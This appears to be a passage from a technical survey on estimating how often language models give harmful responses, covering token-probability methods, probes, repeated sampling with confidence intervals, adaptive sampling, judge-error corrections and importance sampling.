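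Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, developed a way to do this when a model chooses from a fixed list. They first find the pivot token, which is the first token in a response that makes the choice unambiguous. Then they read the probability of each alternative at that position and rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1. If $P_\tau(j)$ is the probability of alternative $j$ at the pivot position $\tau$, the rescaled probability is

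$$b(j) = \frac{P_\tau(j)}{\sum_{k} P_\tau(k)}$$

They average $b(j)$ over several runs of the same prompt. They call it "model belief", without claiming that models have beliefs.

Their test asked GPT-4o to buy Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers, or neither. In the response "I would choose Pampers," the pivot is the token "P", because an "H" in the same place would have begun "Huggies". If "P" has a probability of 0.6, "H" has 0.3, and tokens that don't determine the choice have the remaining 0.1, then $b$ for Pampers is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. A count would record this run as 1.

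Huggies always cost 30 cents per diaper, while Pampers cost from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps, giving 16 scenarios. Sun and Zhang ran each scenario 1,000 times at temperature 1. GPT-4o could word its answer freely, so the position of the pivot varied, averaging about the sixth token. They used a simple rule to find it, taking the first token that named an option. For less predictable responses, they offer a version in which a second language model finds the pivot.

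Over 1,000 runs, the averaged probabilities and the counted choices gave almost identical shares at every price. But the variance of a single run was 0.0046 for the probabilities and 0.1109 for the choices, so counting needs about 24 times as many runs to reach the same precision. Sun and Zhang also estimated how strongly the choice depends on price. They needed 5 runs per scenario with probabilities and 93 with counts to have a 95% chance of landing within 10% of the value from the full data, and 16 and 383 runs to land within 5%. With the newer GPT-5.2, counting needed only about six times as many runs as using probabilities.

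Asking the model to state its own probabilities was no substitute. GPT-4o put its chance of buying Pampers between 42% and 49% at every price, although it almost always chose Pampers when they were cheaper than Huggies.

### Where the gain comes from

Suppose one of the alternatives is harmful, and let $b$ now be its rescaled probability at the pivot. Given the text before the pivot, the model picks the harmful alternative with probability $b$. Averaging $b$ over all the texts that could come before the pivot gives the overall probability of a harmful choice, so $E[b] = p$. Averaged probabilities and counts therefore converge on the same harm rate.

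They differ in how much they vary between runs. A counted choice is 1 or 0, with variance $p(1-p)$. The law of total variance splits this into the variation between different texts before the pivot and the average variation that remains once that text is fixed:

$$p(1-p) = \operatorname{Var}(b) + E[b(1-b)]$$

The first term comes from differences in how likely each beginning makes harm. The second comes from the random draw at the pivot. The variance of a count includes both terms, but the variance of an average of pivot probabilities includes only the first. Averaging the probabilities therefore cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of $p(1-p)/\operatorname{Var}(b)$. In the diaper test, about 96% of the variance arose at the pivot.

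The table shows three ways in which a prompt could have a harm rate of 0.3:

| Type of response | Values of $b$ | Variance before the pivot | Variance at the pivot | Runs to match 1,000 counted choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token answer | Always 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Short introduction, then a choice | 0.2 or 0.4, equally often | 0.01 | 0.20 | 48 |
| Long reasoning, then a choice | 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 907 |

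With a one-token answer, no text comes before the pivot, so a single pass through the model gives the exact rate. Using exact rates also reduces the variance when estimating the average over a set of prompts. Miller calculates that if the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is two thirds lower than with one sampled response per prompt, the same reduction that unlimited resampling would give.

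A single pass can still mislead if the model might refuse instead of giving a letter, because rescaling the letter probabilities leaves out refusals, as Scherrer and colleagues' counts did. If the letter for the harmful option has a probability of 0.06 and the letter for the safe option 0.02, the rescaled harmful share is 0.75, although at most 8% of responses would begin with either letter. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the text answers of instruction-tuned models, and warned against relying on them where refusals are likely.

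The two averages also converge only if the model samples tokens in proportion to the probabilities that the evaluator reads. This requires a temperature of 1 and no setting that excludes unlikely tokens. For a one-token answer at a temperature of 0.5, the evaluator can correct the probabilities by squaring them and rescaling them to sum to 1. If a harmful option has a probability of 0.3 and the only alternative has 0.7, the corrected rate is $0.3^2/(0.3^2 + 0.7^2) = 0.155$. In a longer response, temperature also changes the text before the pivot, so the evaluator has to sample the runs at the temperature of interest.

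### When the answer comes after reasoning

Many models now write a chain of reasoning before they answer. At any point in the chain, there is some probability that the final choice will be harmful, given the text so far. Before the first token, this probability is the harm rate $p$. It moves up or down as the chain develops, and by the end it is close to 0 or 1. Its average over many chains stays at $p$, but its variance grows. The pivot comes near the end, after most of that variance has built up.

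*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how much uncertainty is left at that point. Language models judged answers either immediately or after writing a brief explanation. When GPT-4o picked the better of two answers on one benchmark, the standard deviation of its verdict on a 0-to-1 scale averaged 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell only from 0.318 to 0.215, so reading probabilities could still help with that model. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) also found that reasoning concentrates the probabilities on fewer tokens.

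Reading the probability earlier in the chain would help an evaluator more, but no single token shows it there. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) estimated it for 16 open models on math and science questions by stopping each chain at various points and sampling many continuations from each point. They define a chain as committed when one answer reaches a set probability, such as 0.8, and stays above it until the end. Even for the same model on the same benchmark, the commitment point had a standard deviation of about a third of the chain's length. The method shows when the answer was settled, but it doesn't save sampling, because every estimate requires its own set of continuations.

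Another option is to make the model give its answer before any other text. When Sun and Zhang required a one-word answer, the pivot moved to the first token, but GPT-4o's choices also changed, and how often it chose Pampers became more sensitive to price. An evaluator who did this with a harmful request would get a precise estimate of the harm rate for the modified prompt, not the original one. Miller recommends reading probabilities when a test involves no reasoning, and sampling repeatedly when it does.

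### Scores from possible openings

It's also possible to estimate a model's behavior without generating a response. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, take a prompt, add an opening that the model might have written, and compute its probability. One opening might be "I'm sorry, but I can't provide help on that," and another "Of course, let's work through this step by step." Their score is

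$$s(x) = \ell_{\text{refuse}}(x) - \ell_{\text{agree}}(x)$$

where each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token over a small set of openings. A search program picks the openings whose probabilities differ most between harmful and benign prompts.

Yang and colleagues tested the score as a detector of harmful prompts, using eight open models and five datasets. They report F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and equals 100 for a perfect detector. Average F1 scores ranged from 78.6 to 86.1, comparable to those of several models trained for this task.

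These results validate the score only against yes-or-no labels of the prompts. A high score means the model is likely to refuse, so a prompt labeled harmful can have a high score and a harm rate near zero. The score also averages over tokens, so it isn't the logarithm of the odds of refusing. If a ten-token refusal has an average log-probability of −0.2 and a ten-token agreement has −1.2, the score is 1.0, but the refusal is about 22,000 times as likely as the agreement.

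*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024), the paper on an earlier detector called MULI, came closer to testing against measured rates. It sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of 200 prompts, half of them toxic, and counted the refusals. Each prompt's refusal rate correlated only weakly with the logit of "Sorry" as the first token of the response.

Yet the two measures separated toxic prompts from benign ones almost equally well, with accuracies of 80.5% for the measured refusal rate and 81.0% for the logit. A score can therefore sort prompts about as well as the refusal rate does without accurately predicting how often the model refuses each one. Hu and colleagues built the final version of MULI from the logits of all possible first tokens, and trained and tested it on toxicity labels. On one dataset, it caught 42.5% of toxic prompts while flagging 0.1% of benign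 ones. Those figures don't show how well it would predict a refusal rate, let alone a harm rate.

### Probes on hidden states

Before a model writes its first token, it turns the prompt into long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict something from these hidden states. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how often a model would solve a math problem, then checked the predictions against measured success rates. They measured these rates by sampling 50 answers per problem from the smaller models and 5 from GPT-OSS-20B.

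For two Qwen math models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.64, compared with 0.47 for a prediction based on the words in the problem. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation fell from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.40 at the highest. This drop is consistent with longer reasoning leaving more of the outcome undecided at the end of the prompt. Measuring each rate from five answers also adds noise, which lowers the correlation at every setting.

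Like AUROC, a rank correlation measures only how well the predictions are ordered, so a harm forecast would also need a check of the predicted rates. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested probes against yes-or-no labels too, such as whether the greedy answer was correct. These probes often separated successes from failures well, with a best AUROC of 0.84 on math with greedy decoding.

In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) used a probe partway through the reasoning, after the model had written a question about its own solution. They compared the probe's predictions with the share of completed solutions that were correct. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of a forecast, improved from 0.157 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. These scores are hard to interpret without the average success rate. If a model solved 90% of problems,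 always forecasting 0.9 would score 0.09 against individual outcomes. Both studies tested predictions of correct answers in math, so they don't show how accurately a probe would predict harm rates.

### Many wordings of one choice

The pivot method saves the most samples when the alternatives are plausible at the same position, as the brand names were after "I would choose". Refusals and agreements often diverge earlier. Suppose 90% of responses open with "I can't" and the other 10% open with "Sure". If the evaluator lists "can't" and "Sure" as the alternatives, "can't" has almost no probability at the first position, so every run that opens with "Sure" gives $b \approx 1$ for compliance. "Sure" has almost no probability after "I", so every other run gives $b \approx 0$. The average still converges on 0.1, but no faster than counting compliant responses. Listing "I" as the refusal token would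 give 0.1 in one pass, provided that "I" always leads to a refusal.

Some researchers add up the probabilities of many refusals instead. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) does this with a fixed list, which leaves out any refusal worded differently. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses only the opening "I can't", adding the probabilities of the versions with a straight and a curly apostrophe. This opening covered about 88% of the refusals among 11,000 labeled responses from a small Llama model. Its log-probability separated refusals from other responses with an AUROC of 0.764, again in a test against yes-or-no labels.

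A list of refusal openings that works under greedy decoding can fail at higher temperatures. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 greedy refusals of harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I". When the prompts it had refused were run at temperature 2, 43% of responses diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those matched no known refusal opening.

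### Harm that develops after the opening

Even the exact probability of a refusal wouldn't give the harm rate, because a response that doesn't refuse may still be harmless. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) labeled refusal and harm separately. Of the responses in which a base model didn't refuse an unsafe prompt, 62% were harmful.

The opposite also happens. A response can open with a warning and then give the dangerous instructions, which *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts as compliance. If $q$ is the probability of a refusing opening, the harm rate is

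$$p = q\,h_{\text{refuse}} + (1-q)\,h_{\text{other}}$$

where the two $h$ values are the chances of harm after each kind of opening. Suppose $q$ is 0.9, 2% of responses with a refusing opening turn harmful, and 62% of the others do. The harm rate is then 0.018 + 0.062, or 0.08. Token probabilities can supply $q$, but the evaluator has to sample and judge full responses to estimate the two $h$ values. Jaipersaud and Creager's forced-choice letters predicted the next tool call almost perfectly, but that link held in a setting built around two matching options.

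Some openings barely help predict the outcome. On grade-school math problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, according to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026). Forcing it to start with a less likely token barely changed how often it reached the correct answer.

### Probabilities that the provider hides

All these methods need access that a provider may not give. Hidden-state probes require the model's internal activations, which usually means an open model. The pivot method needs token probabilities and the text leading up to the choice, but some services hide the reasoning and return only the final answer.

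Token probabilities can miss rare choices when the interface reports only the most likely tokens. OpenAI's interface gave Sun and Zhang the probabilities of at most 20 tokens at each position. GPT-4o never chose "neither" in 16,000 runs, and the probability they recovered for that option was also zero. The true probability could still have been one in a million, because such an unlikely token could easily fall outside the top 20.

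## Estimating the rate by counting repeated responses

When a provider hides token probabilities, or when harm develops over a long response, an evaluator can still sample many responses to the same prompt and count the harmful ones. If $k$ of $n$ responses are harmful, the estimated harm rate is $k/n$. This works with any model and requires no theory of how the model generates responses. The main drawback is that measuring rare harm takes a very large number of samples.

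### How far off the count can be

If the draws are independent and all have the same harm rate $p$, then $k/n$ is right on average and has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Evaluators don't know $p$, so they usually substitute $k/n$ for it in the standard error and report a 95% interval of $k/n \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. The interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many draws roughly follow a bell curve. The interval fails when no draw is harmful, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width, as if the evaluator were certain that the rate is zero.

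Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 draws, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is much larger when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 0.01, the interval from 100 draws contains the true rate only about 63% of the time, because 37% of such samples include no harmful response.

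The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by using the exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which a count of $k$ or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which a count of $k$ or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p_L^{\,j} (1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p_U^{\,j} (1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.025$$

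| Harmful responses | Estimate | Interval from the standard error | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.036 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.02 to 0.58 | 0.07 to 0.65 |
| 10 of 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0004 to 0.0016 | 0.0005 to 0.0018 |

When $k = 0$, only the upper limit matters, so an evaluator can put the whole 5% there. The limit is then $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about 0.03 for 100 draws. A good approximation is $3/n$, known as the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for complications they haven't yet observed, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

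Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Bowyer and colleagues consider them too wide in practice and prefer the Wilson interval or one based on the Beta distribution. For 3 harmful responses out of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 0.11 to 0.60. Clopper-Pearson may still be the better choice for a safety claim, despite its extra width, because its coverage is guaranteed.

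In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) computed 99% Clopper-Pearson intervals for a single prompt at two temperatures. They saw no harmful responses at temperature 0.7, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At temperature 1.0 they saw four, and the limits jumped each time one appeared. Until the first harmful response appears, counting can give only an upper limit on the rate.

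### How many draws are enough

The number of draws depends on how precise the estimate has to be relative to the rate. A margin of five percentage points is reasonable for a rate of 0.3 but useless for a rate of 0.01. For a 95% margin of error equal to a fraction $r$ of the rate, an evaluator needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{r^2\,p}$$

| Harm rate | Draws for a 95% chance of any harm | Draws for a margin of ±50% | Draws for a margin of ±20% |
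|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 36 | 225 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,500 | 9,500 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 150,000 | 960,000 |

When harmful responses are rare, the relative precision of the estimated rate depends almost entirely on how many of them are observed. Estimating the rate to within ±20% of its value takes about 100 harmful responses, whether they come from 10,000 samples or a million.

Showing that a rate is low takes fewer draws than measuring it. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on false alarms in detectors of AI-written text, calculates that 2,995 trials without an event put the 95% upper limit below 0.001. However, if a prompt's true rate is half that limit, the chance of seeing no harmful responses in 2,995 draws is only 22%. An evaluator who wants a good chance of confirming the limit should plan for enough draws to confirm it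 even if a few responses are harmful.

The evaluator also has to fix the number of draws in advance. If the harm rate is 0.1 and the evaluator stops at the first harmful response, the observed fraction of harmful responses averages 0.26. Clopper-Pearson intervals require a fixed $n$, so an evaluator who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a method designed for that.

### Borrowing information from other prompts

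When each prompt has only a few sampled responses, an evaluator can improve the estimates by combining each prompt's count of harmful responses with the distribution of rates across the set of prompts. Suppose the rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9. This distribution has a mean of 0.1 and carries as much weight in the estimate as one sampled response. If $h$ of a prompt's ten responses are harmful, the pooled estimate of its rate is $(0.1 + h)/11$. The last column of the table uses parameters of 10 and 90, which describe a set with the same mean but much more similar rates.

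| Harmful responses in ten draws | Own fraction | Pooled, Beta(0.1, 0.9) | Pooled, Beta(10, 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

If the assumed distribution is right, pooling multiplies the average squared error by $n/(a + b + n)$, where $n$ is the number of draws per prompt and $a$ and $b$ are the Beta parameters. With ten draws per prompt, this cuts the error by 9% in the varied set and by 91% in the similar one. With one draw, it would halve the error in the varied set. Pooling therefore helps most when draws are few and rates are similar.

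Pooling can hide a dangerous prompt that doesn't belong with the others. Suppose an evaluator fits the Beta(10, 90) distribution to ordinary requests and then adds a new kind of attack that succeeds every time. If all ten sampled responses are harmful, the pooled estimate is only 0.18. A prompt from the fitted distribution would practically never produce ten harmful responses out of ten, so the evaluator should conclude that the distribution is wrong for this prompt and use the prompt's own count.

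Even with the right distribution, pooling gives low estimates to some prompts with high rates. In a set of 1,000 prompts whose rates follow a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution, about 740 would produce no harmful response in ten draws. Each of these would get an estimate of 0.009, but about 15 of them would have rates above 0.1.

Evaluators can also pool within groups of prompts, such as topics or types of attack. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends generalized linear mixed models, which can do this and also estimate how difficult each test item is.

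### Choosing which prompt to sample next

Giving every prompt the same number of draws wastes many of them on prompts whose behavior is already clear. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead use the results so far to choose which prompt to sample next. They keep a Beta distribution for each prompt's rate and estimate how many prompts have rates above a chosen threshold. Let $\gamma$ be the current probability that a prompt's rate is below the threshold. That prompt contributes $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ to the variance of the count, and the next draw goes to the prompt where it is expected to reduce the variance most.

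Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and each prompt starts with a uniform distribution. An untested prompt has $\gamma = 0.5$ and contributes 0.25. One draw moves $\gamma$ to 0.75 or 0.25, and either result reduces the contribution by 0.0625, to 0.1875. A prompt with three safe draws already has $\gamma = 0.94$, and another draw would reduce its contribution by only 0.004 on average. The untested prompt gets the next draw because the expected reduction is about 16 times as large.

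Kher and colleagues compared this method with cycling through the prompts in order. The method needed 43–44% fewer responses on two benchmarks for AI agents, and over 50% fewer on a benchmark that compares two chat models. They also tested it on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, where the aim was to count the prompts that GPT-4o mini refuses more often than a set threshold. The method didn't help when the threshold was 95%, but it needed 54–84% fewer responses when the threshold was 80% or lower.

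The threshold matters so much because nearly all these prompts had high refusal rates. With a uniform prior on the refusal rate, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that the rate is above 95%, but only 13 to be equally sure that it is above 80%. At the higher threshold, almost every prompt needs many draws, so few draws can be saved.

The same distributions also give an estimate of the lowest refusal rate in the set. With probability 0.9, at least one JailbreakBench request had a refusal rate below 2%, so the model would answer that request almost every time, even if its average refusal rate was high.

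A simpler method suits evaluators who only want the average rate. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes drawing a small pilot sample for each question, then drawing more responses in proportion to the standard deviation of the pilot results. A prompt with a harm rate of 0.5 would get about five times as many further draws as one with a rate of 0.01. But a prompt whose pilot responses are all safe has an estimated standard deviation of zero and gets no further draws. With five pilot draws, this would happen to 59% of prompts with a harm rate of 0.1. Giving every prompt a minimum number of extra draws would avoid this.

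### More prompts or more draws per prompt

An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 responses has to divide it between prompts and repeated draws. For $N$ prompts chosen at random from a larger population and $t$ draws from each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p) + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{t}\right)$$

The table applies this to a population whose rates follow a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution. It also shows what we could conclude under each plan about a single prompt that gave only safe responses.

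| Plan | Standard error of the average | 95% upper limit for a prompt with no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 draw each | 0.009 | 0.95 |
| 100 prompts, 10 draws each | 0.022 | 0.26 |
| 10 prompts, 100 draws each | 0.067 | 0.03 |

Drawing one response per prompt gives the best estimate of the average rate across prompts, but the worst estimate of each prompt's own rate. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different kind of average, assuming that new prompts take no time or money to produce. Good test prompts often take some of either, which favors more draws per prompt than the formula suggests.

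If the evaluator cares only about the prompts in the test, differences between prompts add no error. The remaining error depends on the total number of responses, however the evaluator splits them among the prompts. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *p1* on math and instruction-following tasks by holding the total at 128 responses while changing the number of prompts.

Repeated draws can make an average look more precise than it is. If an evaluator treated ten draws from each of 100 prompts as 1,000 independent results, the standard error would be 0.009 instead of 0.022. Miller advises averaging each prompt's draws first and computing the standard error from those averages. Treating related prompts as independent causes a similar error. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

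### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used repeated draws to check the results of a conventional safety benchmark. The method is named after accelerated stress testing in engineering, where testers heat or shake a component to make it fail sooner. Broadwater stressed the model by raising the temperature setting and drawing many responses.

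The February 2026 study tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. Broadwater first sampled three responses per prompt at temperature 0 to imitate ordinary benchmark practice. The main test used 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.8. GPT-4o mini judged the responses.

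In the three-draw test, the four models had average safety scores between about 0.77 and 0.99. GPT-OSS and Gemma were almost level, but they differed much more in the 100-draw test:

| Result at temperature 0 | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score from 3 draws per prompt | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Harmful responses in 100 draws per prompt | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| No explicit refusal | 0.5% | 14.1% |
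| Incoherent | 6.1% | 0% |
| All failures | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Broadwater concludes that testing with few draws hides real differences in reliability, but the number of draws can't explain why the three-draw and 100-draw results disagree. Both tests used the same prompts at the same temperature, so their averages should agree apart from random error. A safe response scores 1, one without an explicit refusal scores 0.5 and anything else scores 0. The 100-draw results therefore imply safety scores of about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. These differ from the three-draw scores by at least four times as much as random draws typically would. Something else must have differed between the tests, perhaps the judging or the way the models were run.

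Sampling more responses per prompt reduced the share of prompts with no failures for every model, but that can happen even when the average failure rate stays the same.

The totals also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Most of Gemma's failures were responses that didn't explicitly refuse, which the judge had to mark as failures even if they contained no harmful instructions. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text. Gemma had 2.5 times as many failures as GPT-OSS, but 4.2 times as many harmful responses. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, so a higher temperature didn't act as a stress for that model.

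Broadwater found that estimates settled after 20 to 50 draws per prompt and suggested stopping once they do. This is risky when harm is rare, because a prompt with a harm rate of 0.01 has a 61% chance of giving 50 safe responses in a row, and its estimate would then be stable at zero.

Broadwater reports a cost of \$0.95 per model, including the judge, for sampling 50 responses to each of 225 prompts. At that price, the 960,000 responses needed to measure a rate of 0.0001 within 20% would cost about \$81 for one prompt. With that many responses, the judge's mistakes would be a bigger problem than the cost.

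### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss harmful responses and can flag safe ones. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of harmful responses it labels harmful, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of safe responses it labels harmful. The observed rate is then

$$p_{\text{obs}} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the true harm rate is 0.001, the sensitivity is 0.9 and the false-positive rate is 0.01. The observed rate is 0.0009 + 0.00999, or about 0.011, eleven times the true rate. Only about 8% of the flagged responses are harmful. Drawing more responses would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

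Solving the equation for $p$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

$$\hat p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - f}{s - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language model judges. It estimates $s$ and $f$ from responses that people have also labeled, and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. In simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals from the uncorrected labels almost never did.

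The correction fails at low harm rates because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, which in the example are 0.01 and 0.01089. Suppose people label 1,000 safe responses to estimate the false-positive rate. If the judge flags 13 of them, the corrected harm rate is −0.0024, and if it flags 7, the rate is 0.0044. Either count could easily occur by chance. To reduce the resulting standard error to a fifth of the true rate, people would have to label about 310,000 safe responses.

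A person can instead check every response that the judge flags. In 10,000 draws, the judge would flag about 109 responses, and a careful reader would find the 9 that are harmful. The estimate would be 0.0009, slightly too low because the judge missed one. Kher and colleagues similarly used a list of phrases to mark refusals among the JailbreakBench responses, then checked the rest by hand.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking $J = s - f$ before trusting a correction, because the variance of the corrected rate grows in proportion to $1/J^2$. A high $J$ is not enough to justify trusting the correction when harm is rare, since the judge in the example has a $J$ of 0.89 but a false-positive rate ten times the rate of harmful output it is used to measure.

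Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge's errors on one model's responses and using the result to correct another's. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Using a shared correction on these questions gave a confident result in favor of the wrong model.

A judge's errors can also vary by prompt. A judge with an average false-positive rate of 1% might flag 1% of the safe responses to every prompt, or it might flag every safe response to one prompt in 100. In the second case, that prompt would appear to have a harm rate of 1 no matter how many responses are sampled.

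Using several judges can help more than repeating the same judgments. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge 141 responses to safety prompts. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result. Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings of the judging prompt, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. Using five wordings and repeating every judgment eight times would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many judgments as one judge with one wording. Comparing judges won't reveal a mistake that they all make, though.

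### What breaks the independence of draws

All these calculations assume that every draw has the same harm rate and that no draw affects another. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses Clopper-Pearson intervals to test automated control systems, resets its simulator with fresh randomness before each trial so that nothing carries over. Tests of language models also need to prevent carryover between draws.

Responses may not be independent if every draw uses the same seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator. Reusing the seed can produce the same response every time. One hundred identical safe responses then count as one draw, so the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.95 instead of 0.03.

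Shared conversation history can also make responses dependent. If an evaluator repeats a request within one conversation, each response becomes part of the next prompt. A model that has just refused may be more likely to refuse again, and the later responses no longer measure the rate for the original prompt. Even weak correlation can make a sample much less informative. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 responses in ten conversations of 100 requests each, and responses in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.05. The sample is then only about as informative as 168 independent draws. Starting a new conversation for each draw, with any memory feature turned off, prevents this dependence.

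A provider may also update the model during the test. Suppose a prompt has a harm rate of 0 for the first 500 draws and 0.04 for the next 500. About 20 of the 1,000 responses would be harmful, and a count of 20 gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.012 to 0.031, which contains neither version's harm rate. Requesting a fixed version of the model reduces this risk, and recording the time of each draw lets the evaluator check whether the rate changed during the test.

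## Estimating rates too small to observe directly

In April 2026, Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses from each of five open models to each of 313 harmful requests, over 15 million responses in all, at temperature 1.0. The requests were plain questions, without wording added to get past a model's safeguards. The table compares the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response when sampled with the share that produced one under greedy decoding.

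| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few draws per request, Llama 3.1 8B produced harm on fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but after about 1,000 draws per request it had produced harm on more. This suggests that Qwen had more requests with rates high enough to show up early, while Llama had more with very low rates. We can't tell from these counts which model does more harm overall, because one request with a rate of 0.5 adds as much to the total as 5,000 requests with a rate of 0.0001.

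Olmo produced no harmful responses to 82% of the requests when each was sampled 10,000 times, but any one of those requests could still have a harm rate of up to 0.0003, at 95% confidence. If users sent such a request a million times a day, that would mean up to 300 harmful responses daily. Some of the harmful labels may also be mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one of the 10,000 responses for 63% of safe requests.

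Below this level, counting harmful responses soon becomes impractical. Measuring a rate of 0.000001 to within 20% would take about 96 million sampled responses for a single prompt.

### Sampling from a second model

Importance sampling needs fewer draws because it takes them from a second model, in which harm is common. It then corrects for the difference between the two models. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the second model does. The harm rate is the total probability of the harmful responses, and multiplying and dividing each term by $Q$ doesn't change it:

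$$p = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, J(x, y) = \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\, \frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\, J(x, y)$$

The last sum is an average over the second model's responses. Each safe response counts as 0, and each harmful one counts as its weight, $w(y) = P(y \mid x)/Q(y \mid x)$. An evaluator can therefore draw $n$ responses from the second model and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\, J(x, y_i)$$

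Every term has an expected value of $p$, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average for any $n$. This requires that the second model can produce every harmful response that the original can, because any it can't produce would drop out of the sum.

To find a response's weight, the evaluator runs the finished response through both models, divides the original model's probability for each token by the second model's, and multiplies these ratios together. Small differences in the ratio per token can change the weight greatly. In a 50-token response, a ratio of 0.87 for every token gives a weight of $0.87^{50}$, or about 0.001, while a ratio of 0.80 gives about 0.00001.

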